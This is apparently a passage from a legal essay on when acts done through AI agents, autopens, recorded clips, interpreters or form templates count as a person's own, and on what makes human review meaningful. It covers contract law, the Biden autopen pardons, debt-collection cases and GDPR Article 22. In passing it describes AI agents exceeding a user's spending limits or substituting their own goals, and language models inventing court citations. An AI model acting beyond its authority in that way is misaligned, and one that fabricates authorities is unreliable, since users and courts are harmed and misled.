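Neither UETA nor the Model Law requires human review for an act to be attributed to a person. When a court decides whose order it was, it doesn't matter whether the user read the order or was asleep when it was placed. Supervision matters mostly later, when the parties argue about mistake, proof or authority.

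A user who approved a screen that clearly showed the quantity will struggle to claim that she couldn't have expected it. UETA's rule about slips is even stricter, because it doesn't apply if she had an opportunity to correct the slip. The drafters suggested that a seller could provide this opportunity with a confirmation screen that repeats the order. A customer who clicks through that screen without reading it has still had the opportunity, so she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

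Supervision also produces evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends logs that record what an agent did, when and why, partly because they could help show that the user authorized the agent's actions. Such a log could undermine a false claim of hacking, or help a user who rejected an order that the agent then sent anyway.

Limits on an agent's authority help the user most when the other party can see them. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. The seller has no reason to know about the limit, so Article 8 wouldn't help the buyer. The Future of Privacy Forum describes payment protocols that can let a merchant see how much the user has authorized. A merchant who received that information and still took the £250 could hardly deny knowing that the buyer didn't expect the purchase.

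Human review can still be compulsory for other reasons. The Model Law does not override any statute that requires human oversight of AI, and a contract can require a person to carry out a particular step. A court could then refuse to enforce an order placed without the required review.

### Terms that businesses can write for themselves

Businesses can put similar rules in their own contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* offers terms for this purpose, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are preparing for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The text of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the Institute hasn't adopted.

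Under the draft, neither party may challenge a contract solely because a system made it without human supervision, and whoever uses a system bears the legal effects of its actions. The draft makes an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which it defines in three alternative ways. Suppose a hotel's contract with a linen supplier allows automated orders of up to €10,000. The hotel limits its own system to €2,000, but the system orders €6,000 worth. The order is unexpected if the parties chose the definition based on limits the user set, but not if they chose the one based on limits in the contract. Under the third definition, it depends on what the parties could reasonably expect from that kind of system.

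Because of this choice, the supplier could lose a sale over a limit it never saw. Three of the draft's four options on attribution release the user from an unexpected outcome whether or not the other side could have known that the user did not expect it. Article 8 of the Model Law would protect the supplier in that situation. The fourth option is more cautious. It requires the user to object promptly, after which both parties review the action and may agree to release her.

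One of the more generous options also lets the user accept an unexpected deal by giving prompt notice, which resembles ratification. The hotel could then keep the unexpected deals that favour it and disown the bad ones, the behaviour that worried Desai and Riedl. Under another option, the user is bound unless she promptly gives notice that she rejects the deal. Monitoring would then matter legally, because a hotel that checked its orders once a month might discover an unwanted deal too late to reject it.

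### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, concerns harm rather than contracts. It passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 and became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

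The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* "narrow but targeted". The ban does not make anyone automatically liable, and a user can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the developer is partly to blame.

Those arguments may let a defendant raise much of what the ban seems to exclude. Yao would release a user whose agent replaced her goal with one of its own. In California, she couldn't plead that the agent had acted autonomously, but she could argue that no reasonable user would have foreseen what it did. A court would then probably consider what limits she had set and whether she had ignored earlier warnings. How well she supervised the agent could therefore affect how much she has to pay, even though it has almost no effect on whether an order is legally hers.

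## Court and agency rulings on speaking and signing through a device

Statutes on electronic contracts can attribute an order to the bakery owner even if she was asleep when her AI agent sent it. The law is stricter about acts that a particular person must perform. A president, for example, can't appoint an agent to decide which bills become law. But people can perform even these acts through a machine or someone else's hand if they keep enough control. The clearest cases involve live direction, the closest form of supervision.

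### Signing with another hand

An autopen is a machine that holds a pen and reproduces someone's signature. The US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it", and the White House asked the Justice Department whether signing by autopen would meet that requirement. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005), an opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that it would. An autopen could be useful if, for instance, the president is travelling when a bill needs to take effect at once to prevent a government shutdown. The Office advises the executive branch on the law, and its opinions carry weight there, but they aren't court rulings.

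The Office's lawyers began with what "sign" meant when the Constitution was new. In 1701 an English chief justice held that if a man told someone else to endorse a bill of exchange (a written order to pay money) in his name, it was the same as endorsing it himself. American courts took the same view. A Kentucky court explained in 1830 that a principal is liable on a contract his agent signs in his name "because, in law, the signature is his".

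In most of these cases the agent had authority to decide as well as to sign. The Office reasoned that someone who can delegate both the decision and the signing can certainly delegate the signing alone. It admitted that the old cases seldom separated the two, because delegating both was so easy. The inference is sensible, but the Office drew it itself rather than taking it from the cases.

Another group of cases, on sealed deeds, is closer to live direction. An agent normally needed written authority under seal to sign a sealed deed for someone else, unless the principal was present and told the agent to sign. Courts then treated the signing as the principal's personal act, with no delegation involved. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote a treatise on agency, compared it to the principal holding the pen while another person guided his hand. But in 1848 a North Carolina court refused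 to extend the exception to a deed that an agent had signed elsewhere. The principal couldn't see what the agent was doing and could only trust her to follow his directions.

That is a problem for a president who telephones an instruction from abroad. The Office answered that presence mattered because it gave the principal control, and that a specific authorization gives control too. This moves the arrangement from live direction towards approval, because the president doesn't watch the pen move but has already accepted the particular document it will sign.

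Earlier government lawyers had loosened the requirement gradually. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt allowed a Treasury Secretary who was too ill to write to use a stamp, provided he kept it in his own possession and either applied it himself or had someone apply it in front of him. Wirt assumed that the Secretary could see well enough that nobody could pass off one paper as another. By 1917 the department no longer required the signer to be present. The official responsible for federal farm loan bonds could have his signature engraved on bonds "identified by number or other description" if he first satisfied himself that the certificate on them was true. The signature still had to be his "own conscious and deliberate act".

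### The decision to sign

The Office cautioned that the president may not delegate the decision to approve a bill. It quoted an attorney general who in 1855 called the decision a personal act, "like the vote of a Senator". Once the president has decided, applying the signature is a clerical task that a subordinate or a machine can do.

The department's older advice on appointments shows what kind of decision it expected from the president. In 1926 it accepted printed signatures on postmasters' commissions, as long as the president had first directed that each commission go to a named person for a named office. In 1954 it suggested that the president sign one memorandum listing a batch of US marshals by name and that a machine sign all their commissions.

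So one decision can cover many documents, if the person knows which documents they are. A president who told his staff to sign commissions for any suitable candidate would have delegated the choice of whom to appoint. On the same reasoning, he couldn't have an AI agent read each bill and sign those that met his criteria. The bakery owner, however, could have an agent order flour that way. Lawyers fall in between, and courts have objected to facsimile signatures on form letters that no lawyer had really considered.

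### The autopen pardons

President Trump has argued since March 2025 that pardons President Biden issued by autopen are void. According to Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"* (2025), he claimed that nobody had explained the documents to Biden and that Biden hadn't approved them. In December 2025 he extended the claim to every document signed by autopen in Biden's name.

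The objection to the autopen itself is weak. Jacobson (2025) points out in *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons* that the Constitution's clause on pardons doesn't mention a signature, although the clause on bills does. A federal appeals court has held that clemency doesn't even need a document. James Rosemond, who was serving several life sentences, argued that Trump had commuted his sentences in a December 2020 phone call with two of Rosemond's supporters. They reported that Trump said "I want to do this" and "I'm gonna do it", and told the people with him to get Rosemond home for Christmas.

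Agee (2024) wrote for the court in *James Rosemond v. Richard Hudgins* that clemency needs no writing. Rosemond still lost, even though the court assumed that his supporters' account of a call with Trump was true. The prison warden had argued that Trump's words expressed a plan to commute the sentence but didn't commute it. Between the call and the end of his term, Trump signed clemency warrants for 193 people, and Rosemond wasn't among them. The case suggests that a president can grant clemency without putting it in writing, but that someone relying on an unwritten decision has to show that the president made one.

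The remaining question is whether Biden himself decided. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he "made every decision" and that his staff used the autopen because so many people were involved. But according to the paper's account, quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2025), assistants who had not been in the room wrote up his oral decisions. They apparently relied on what his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and another senior adviser told them, then sent the final version to the aide who handled the autopen. According to The Dallas Express, Zients emailed his approval on Biden's last night in office for the autopen to sign a batch of pardons, including one for Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist.

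The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* reports that Republicans on the House Oversight Committee concluded that such an email "does not prove that President Biden had made the decision himself". A second-hand record is weaker evidence than a list with the president's initials on it, but that weakness doesn't show that somebody else made the decision. Brian Kalt, a law professor whom Jacobson interviewed, thinks the government would have to prove that Biden did not authorize a pardon. Another, Frank Bowman, thinks Biden's own statement is enough to settle the question. That statement can only be evidence of what Biden decided in office, because a former president presumably can no longer ratify a pardon.

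The large group commutations are a harder case. The *New York Times* reported that Biden didn't approve every name in these groups but settled the criteria for qualifying. That looks more like standing instructions than approval, and it falls short of the list of names that the Justice Department recommended for marshals in 1954. One set of commutations covered "the offenses described to the Department of Justice". The Daily Signal's *'HIGHLY PROBLEMATIC'* reports that a department official complained that the president hadn't made clear what this meant, and asked for a list of offenses for each inmate.

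Biden's defenders can answer that he decided who received clemency by choosing the criteria. Presidents have long granted amnesty to whole classes of people, notably after wars, without signing a pardon for each person. If the criteria were precise enough that any competent clerk would have produced the same list, Biden chose the people on it. The argument is weaker the more judgment the criteria left to his staff.

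No court appears to have ruled on whether the autopen pardons are valid. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Justice Department decided it couldn't legally block Biden's sentence reductions. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites a source who said prosecutors had dropped a criminal investigation because they found no legal basis to pursue it. Justice Department officials disputed that the investigation had closed in Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026). A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from moving 20 prisoners with commuted death sentences to its harshest prison, but the ruling concerned their right to a fair process (Kunzelman, *Trump administration can't move former death row inmates to supermax prison*).

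Senator Rand Paul, who wants Fauci prosecuted, has said that the only way to test a pardon is to charge someone who received one, according to The Hill. In July, Charles (2026) reported in *Trump Just Said What He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* that Trump doubts the autopen was used properly but won't challenge Fauci's pardon. A Senate committee voted in August to hold Fauci in contempt for refusing to testify. Even if prosecutors took up that case, it wouldn't necessarily test the pardon, because the pardon doesn't cover anything he did after January 2025 (OPB, *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress*, 2026).

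### Recorded clips with a live caller

With soundboard software, a telemarketer talks to people by playing recorded clips. The telemarketer listens to a question, such as one about the price, and picks the clip that answers it. If no clip fits, the telemarketer can break in and speak. Regulators had to decide whether this was a conversation or a robocall.

The US Federal Trade Commission generally bars sales calls that deliver "a prerecorded message" unless the recipient has agreed in writing. Mehta (2017), the trial judge in a lawsuit by the soundboard industry, describes how the Commission's staff reached opposite conclusions seven years apart. In 2009, when a telemarketing firm asked about its soundboard calls, the staff replied that the rule didn't cover them because it was aimed at calls that allow no interaction. In a soundboard call, they wrote, a live agent "controls the content and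 continuity of what is said", which is close to a definition of live direction.

In November 2016 the staff withdrew this advice. Consumers had complained that the clips didn't answer what they said and that no live operator stepped in. According to the FTC (2018), this happened to some consumers even when they asked for a live agent. The staff also had evidence that operators were handling more than one call at a time. An operator listening to one customer can't choose a considered reply to another, so these calls lacked the feature that justified the 2009 advice.

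The staff also relied on the wording of the rule, writing that soundboard calls "do, in fact, 'deliver a prerecorded message'". That is true even if the operator gives one customer full attention and chooses every clip with care, so on this reading live direction makes no difference. Without this second argument, the two letters would be consistent, and a recorded call would count as live only while a person was really directing it.

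The reading fits the rule's purpose, which is to spare people unwanted recorded sales calls. Someone may still be legally responsible for the words in the clips. If an operator plays a clip promising free delivery, the company will have trouble arguing that it promised nothing because the voice was a recording.

The Soundboard Association, a trade group, sued over the 2016 letter. It argued that the agency should have invited public comment first, and that the rule violated free speech by treating charity calls to past donors more leniently than calls to new ones. Mehta rejected both arguments. In April 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, dismissed the case because the letter expressed only the staff's opinion and so wasn't a "final agency action" that the court could review, according to Justia's summary of *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). The court also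 vacated Mehta's ruling, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

The D.C. Circuit therefore didn't decide whether soundboard calls are robocalls. The Commission told marketers afterwards that its message "has not changed". The staff's opinion hadn't changed, but the court hadn't endorsed it, and the staff had acknowledged in their 2016 letter that it didn't bind the Commission.

### Speaking through an interpreter

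US courts have often treated an interpreter's words as those of the person speaking through the interpreter, even though that person usually can't check them as a soundboard operator can by listening to each clip.

The rule against hearsay generally keeps a witness from repeating what someone else said out of court to prove that it was true. A defendant's own statements are an exception when the prosecution uses them. But if a police officer heard the statement only in an interpreter's English, the defence can object that the officer is repeating the interpreter's words. Under the "language conduit" rule, courts treat the interpreter as a channel and the statement as the defendant's own.

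In *United States v. Nazemian*, a 1991 drug case, the federal appeals court for the western states made this depend on the circumstances. It listed four factors:

1. Who supplied the interpreter.
2. Whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead or distort.
3. The interpreter's qualifications and language skill.
4. Whether what people did after the conversation was consistent with the translation.

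The factors make up for the speaker's inability to check the translation. A defendant who chose every sentence in Persian directed the conversation as it happened, but the English words are hers only if the interpreter added and omitted nothing. If she then arrives at the time and place the interpreter mentioned, the translation was probably right.

The federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states took a different view in *United States v. Charles* (2013). A border officer had questioned a traveller through an interpreter on the telephone. The court held that, under the constitutional right to confront witnesses, the English statements were the interpreter's, so the defendant should have had a chance to cross-examine the interpreter. It upheld her conviction anyway, because the law hadn't been clear enough for the trial judge's mistake to count as obvious. The courts disagree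 partly about the purpose of attribution. A court can consider a translation reliable enough to treat as the defendant's words and still want her lawyer to be able to question whoever produced it.

Translation software has no motive of its own to mislead, and nobody can cross-examine it. The obvious difficulty is that it may translate badly. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The program produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which literally means "Can I find the car?" A federal judge excluded the drugs found in the search because the government hadn't shown that the driver gave valid consent.

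The trooper chose his words one exchange at a time and meant to ask a clear question, but the driver received a different one. *Cruz-Zamora* was about consent, not hearsay, so the judge didn't have to decide who counted as the speaker of the Spanish words. The case still shows that directing what goes into a machine live isn't enough if the machine changes the content. This is less of a concern with an autopen, which can hardly turn a signature on one bill into a signature on another.

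### AI-generated voices on the telephone

A program can now speak in anyone's voice without that person's involvement. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. A political consultant had arranged the calls. Although the voice sounded like Biden's, the words weren't his because he had chosen none of them.

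The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That statute, which is separate from the Federal Trade Commission's rule, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Consumer Finance Monitor explains that such calls to mobile phones generally need the recipient's consent. The FCC refused to exempt technology said to be equivalent to a live agent. One of its bureaus had already applied the statute to soundboard calls in 2020.

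In August 2024 the Commission proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. It also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology, including AI, to speak on the telephone. The exemption would protect some of the clearest cases of live direction, such as a person who types each sentence for a synthetic voice to read out. The Commission's interpretations now carry less weight in court, because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the statute.

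Suppose the bakery owner loses her voice and calls the flour supplier's mobile phone, typing each reply for a synthetic voice to speak. She hears the supplier's questions and decides how to answer, so the words are as much hers as a signature made at her direction. She may still need the supplier's consent to use the synthetic voice. If an AI agent composes the replies while she listens, she is only monitoring, even if she could interrupt at any moment. She may well owe for the flour it orders, but the rulings on autopens and interpreters give the supplier little basis for saying that she spoke the words.

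## Rulings on templates and very short human review

A president can sign a bill by autopen because he has already decided to approve that bill. American debt collectors have sent letters with a lawyer's name and printed signature when the lawyer had made no such decision about the letter, and courts have had to rule on whether these letters really come from the lawyer.

The question arises under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal statute that bars collectors from misleading debtors, including by falsely implying that a message "is from an attorney". A lawyer's letter frightens people more than a collection agency's does because it suggests that someone qualified has looked at the debt and may sue.

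### Letters that no lawyer had considered

Cabranes (1993) describes in *Christ Clomon, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Philip D. Jackson, Defendant-appellant* how a collection agency pursued about a million debtors a year for a magazine publisher. One of them, Christ Clomon, allegedly owed $9.42 for magazines. A computer put each debtor's name, account number and balance into a form letter, had it printed and folded, and sent further letters on a fixed schedule. Five of the six letters Clomon received bore the facsimile signature of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel. Jackson had approved the forms and the procedure for sending them, but he never saw Clomon's letters or file and didn't know who any of the recipients were.

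Jackson supervised through standing instructions, which would have been enough to make a computer's order for car parts the carmaker's own, but the court held that they weren't enough here. His signature implied that he had controlled or supervised the sending of the letter and had formed an opinion about the debtor's case. He had done neither, so the letters were not "from" him in any meaningful sense. Jackson objected that his letterhead was accurate and that small debts can be collected economically only by mass mailing. Cabranes conceded that mass mailing may sometimes be the only feasible method, but said it still can't be deceptive.

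A lawyer who looks at each account has a better argument. David Dickerson, a lawyer whose case reached the federal appeals court in Chicago in 2002, had worked in debt collection for more than 25 years. A bank sent him about 2,000 overdue credit card accounts a month. His staff and computers removed duplicates, bankrupt debtors and residents of three states where he didn't send letters. Rovner recounts in *Nielsen, Ann L. v. Dickerson, David D* that Dickerson then read the printouts himself, taking about two minutes for a page of forty accounts. At that rate, he spent about three seconds on each account and would have needed about 100 minutes for 2,000.

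The court agreed with the trial judge that this was only a "veneer" of compliance. Dickerson had looked for typing errors and missing data, but had never considered whether a particular person owed the money or should be sued. The rest of the arrangement supported this conclusion. The bank chose the debtors, could stop any letter, handled the replies, never asked Dickerson to sue anyone, and paid him $2.45 a letter whether or not the debtor paid.

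Rovner therefore went further than the court in Clomon's case and held that the bank was "the true source" of the letters. The Act does not normally cover a bank collecting its own debts, but it does cover one that uses somebody else's name to do so, so the bank was liable along with Dickerson.

### A lawsuit approved in four seconds

Daniel Bock's case concerned a lawsuit instead of a letter. He had run up a credit card debt of about $8,000, which a company called Midland Funding bought and passed to the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler. McNulty (2014), the trial judge, sets out the firm's procedure in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*:

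1. Staff who weren't lawyers checked that Midland's electronic file was complete.
2. An outside company's program looked for debtors who were dead, bankrupt or impossible to locate. The firm's own program repeated much of this and looked for signs that the debtor had paid or hired a lawyer.
3. The firm sent a collection letter and waited 35 days. Other employees then checked for disputes, expired time limits and any restrictions the client had set.
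4. Another team confirmed the debtor's address and county, filled in a standard complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and put it in a queue.
5. A lawyer, Ralph Gulko, saw the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the account, with any warnings, on another. If they matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good". This added his electronic signature and sent the complaint off for filing.

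Gulko was the only lawyer in the process. He usually reviewed 300 to 400 complaints a day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673 and approved 663. The firm's computer records show that Bock's file, one of the 673, was open for four seconds. The time he spent on the others is not known, but even an eight-hour day spent on nothing else would have allowed an average of only 43 seconds for each complaint.

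The approval rate is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. Several rounds of checks had already removed the doubtful cases, so a careful reviewer might also have approved nearly everything, and the ten rejections suggest that Gulko was at least looking at the screen. McNulty didn't object to the automation itself, writing that the Act "does not mandate drudgery". He was more troubled that neither a person nor a program had examined the card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland. The complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the debt, and Gulko couldn't have verified this from his two monitors, however long he spent on the review.

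McNulty held that a signed complaint misleads the debtor unless the lawyer drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim. He took this standard from the rules of court, chiefly New Jersey's version of the federal Rule 11, under which a lawyer's signature certifies much the same things. Another judge had set a stricter standard in a 2009 New York case, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz*, requiring the lawyer to read at least the card agreement and the client's own file on the debtor.

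### Whether the short review injured anyone

Pressler appealed, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint brief supporting Bock. The agencies argued that it is deceptive to file a collection suit without meaningfully reviewing it first, according to the CFPB's summary, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*.

The appeals court never decided whether they were right. While the case was pending, the US Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that someone can't sue in federal court over a bare breach of a procedural right in a statute. The person must have suffered a concrete injury, which is part of the requirement called standing. In July 2016 Rendell (2016), writing for the court in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Bock had suffered such an injury.

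In his second *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* opinion, McNulty (2017) found that Bock had been harmed and restored his $1,000 judgment. Pressler had a good argument against this. Bock didn't deny owing the money, the right creditor had sued him in the right place for the right amount, and he had a lawyer when he settled. If Gulko's work was poor, the person who lost out was surely the client who paid for it. McNulty rejected this argument because debtors, though they have no right to a lawyer's review, do have a right not to be misled about whether one took place. A debtor who wrongly thinks that a lawyer has vetted the claim may pay for counsel he doesn't need, or accept a bad settlement because he can't afford any.

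That reasoning is less secure since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court reaffirmed that a plaintiff must show real harm, whatever rights a statute creates. McNulty had held that Bock needed to show only the deception itself. Even before *TransUnion*, in a similar suit over a complaint filed by the firm Messerli & Kramer, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin noted evidence of mill-like pleading but also "legitimate issues" about the plaintiff's standing. The National Consumer Law Center's review of 2025 appeals rulings (NCLC, 2026) shows that courts still disagree about standing in debt collection cases, though none of those rulings concerned a lawyer's involvement. A debtor who paid money because of the false impression would have a stronger case for standing than one who was merely given that impression.

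### Judgment in under a minute

Raizy Felberbaum lost a case that looks, by the clock, much like these. The lawyer who approved her collection letter may have spent less than a minute on her account, and other people or software had done several of the steps. The federal appeals court in New York still found his review meaningful. The Second Circuit's *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* (2023) repeats three factors from the court's earlier case law:

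- what information the lawyer reviewed
- how much time the lawyer spent on the file
- whether the decision to send the letter involved any legal judgment

The court relied mostly on the third factor. In a sworn statement, the lawyer described the documents he had read and said he had concluded from them that his client owned the account, Felberbaum had incurred the debt, the balance was due, and neither fraud nor bankruptcy prevented its collection. Gulko could not have made the same statement about who owned Bock's debt. The court added that it had never set a minimum time for review.

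The decision is a limited guide because it isn't binding precedent and it concerned a letter, whereas a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies more. The evidence that the lawyer had used his judgment also came from the lawyer himself. Felberbaum's side could show that the lawyer might have been quick, but not what he was thinking. If courts usually accept such statements, a firm could satisfy the courts by writing a good review procedure and having its lawyers swear that they followed it.

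Review time is useful evidence mainly when it is too short for the reviewer to exercise any judgment. The number of cases is a cruder measure. According to ABA Journal's *Consumer agency alleges law firm collected money from people*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused the New York firm Forster & Garbus of suing without meaningful attorney involvement. The firm had filed more than 99,000 lawsuits between 2014 and 2016 with 10 or 11 lawyers and two name partners. Spread evenly, that is roughly ten lawsuits per lawyer per working day, which leaves far more time for each than Gulko had. A court would have to know what the lawyers did with that time to decide such a case.

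### Critics of the doctrine

Debt collectors' lawyers think courts shouldn't ask how much a lawyer reviewed a debt. Narita, who defends such firms, argues in *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA* that the Act never mentions "meaningful involvement", and that Congress banned deception but left the regulation of lawyers to the courts that license them. In his view, a lawyer and client are entitled to decide how much review a small debt deserves, and a judge who second-guesses them intrudes on their confidential dealings. He reads *Clomon* narrowly, as a case about letters that explicitly and falsely claimed a lawyer had studied the debt.

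McNulty's 2017 opinion answers part of this. If a firm owes debtors only the truth, it may review as little as it likes, provided it doesn't pretend otherwise. But this doesn't answer Narita's complaint about intrusion, because a court still has to examine how the lawyer worked to find out whether the implied claim of review was true. Narita's narrow reading of *Clomon* is harder to defend. The court did rely on the wording of the letters, but it found first that the letterhead and signature were misleading by themselves.

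In 2019 the Bureau tried to replace the three factors with a more predictable test. It proposed to treat lawyers as meaningfully involved if they drafted or reviewed the document, personally reviewed the information behind it, and concluded that the claims had legal and factual support. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's final collections rule* (2020), the Bureau dropped the idea a year later because consumer advocates found the test too lenient, while the industry doubted that the Bureau had authority to make the rule and expected the rule to cause more litigation. The standard is therefore still argued case by case. The Bureau maintained that the doctrine has a basis in the statute, although it had lost at least one case of this kind at trial.

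### A signature the lawyer cannot disown

Gulko's complaint was misleading because no lawyer had really considered it, but it still had legal effect as a lawsuit. Bock had to answer it or risk losing by default. He settled for $3,000, and McNulty's ruling didn't give him the money back. It seems paradoxical that a document can bind everyone as the lawyer's own when, under another statute, it isn't really from the lawyer.

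The two conclusions are consistent because they concern different things. Whether a document is "from" a lawyer under the debt collection statute depends on what its reader was led to believe, while the rules of court concern what the signer has undertaken. The first conclusion also depends on the second. The complaint deceived Bock only because Gulko's signature counted as his assurance that he had read it and looked into the claim. If typing "GD" had not been Gulko's act, he would have given no assurance that could be false.

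A firm may be able to avoid giving the assurance in a letter by including a disclaimer. The Second Circuit accepts one that makes clear, even to the least sophisticated consumer, that no lawyer is yet acting in that capacity. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, gave no effect to a disclaimer on the back of a letter, and McNulty compared lawyers' letters of this kind to Magritte's painting of a pipe with the caption "This is not a pipe". A disclaimer would hardly work on a complaint, because the lawyer's signature is itself the certification.

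Lawyers who file briefs written by AI have been learning the same lesson. Language models sometimes invent court decisions or quotations, so a lawyer who doesn't check them may sign a brief that misstates the law. In early 2026, Julie Robinson, a federal judge in Kansas, dealt with such briefs in a patent case brought by Lexos. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two of the company's lawyers hadn't read the documents before filing. A third had read them but hadn't checked the citations, though he had found a bad one in an earlier brief. Robinson wrote that each had a duty under Rule 11 to make sure what they signed rested on existing law. According to Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse*, the court found that all five people who signed had violated the rule.

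None of them could have escaped liability under Rule 11 by proving that they hadn't read a word, because failing to read was the violation. The same proof would have helped the debtor in a dispute over whether a letter was really from a lawyer.

Other courts have reached the same result with different penalties:

- The federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 for a reply brief that AI had largely or wholly written, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). The court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), noted that it had earlier decided against a special rule for generative AI because the existing ones were sufficient.
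- A California appeals court held in July that lawyers can't delegate the duty to verify their authorities, and imposed $1,500 (Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026)).
- A judge in New York ended a case against the side whose lawyer had filed false citations. As Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports, the lawyer also had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

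Courts disagree more about lawyers whose names are on a brief they had little to do with. A Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach and fined two of them $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local counsel, had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. His lack of time affected the penalty but not the finding of breach. The District of Columbia's highest court struck out a brief over four nonexistent citations and stated that every lawyer at the firm who signed bore "some responsibility". ComplexDiscovery reports that a senior judge wrote separately to urge a narrower reading. Extending sanctions to lawyers who never signed seems harder to justify, and Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope".

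Checking citations might not be enough either. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes a brief that cited only real cases but referred to a lawyer's declaration that didn't exist. The article uses a phrase from the debt collection cases, "meaningful attorney involvement", to describe what was missing. The comparison fits because Dickerson had also checked his data for errors without forming a view of his own. But sanctions will probably remain concentrated on fake citations, because a judge can prove in minutes that a case doesn't exist, while it is much harder to prove that nobody thought about an argument.

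### When human review makes a decision human

A collection firm puts a lawyer's name on automated work so that the debtor will believe a lawyer was involved. A company that uses software to reject loans or dismiss workers has a different reason to name a person, because stricter rules may otherwise apply under European data protection law.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Having an employee click a button isn't enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Under guidelines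 that European regulators revised in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and a company can't avoid the article by "fabricating" human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeals court found that Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge or how they had influenced the outcome. It concluded that their part was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation of the logic behind the decisions. As in *Felberbaum*, the outcome depended on evidence of judgment, but here the company had to produce that evidence.

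In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, neither company might have to answer for the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't be the decision-maker and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

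The reasoning resembles the ruling on Dickerson's letters. In both cases, judges looked past whoever took the last step and traced the choice to where it was really made, from the lawyer back to the bank in *Nielsen* and from the bank back to the credit agency in *SCHUFA*. The Court of Justice didn't say how strongly a bank must rely on the score for this reasoning to apply. A bank clerk who follows the score 98.5% of the time might be deferring to it or agreeing with it after a proper review.

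Britain has now put the test in a statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts.

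In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They should consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and must be able to go against the recommendation in practice. A job title and the formal power to override the system are therefore not enough, particularly since experiments show that people readily defer to machines.

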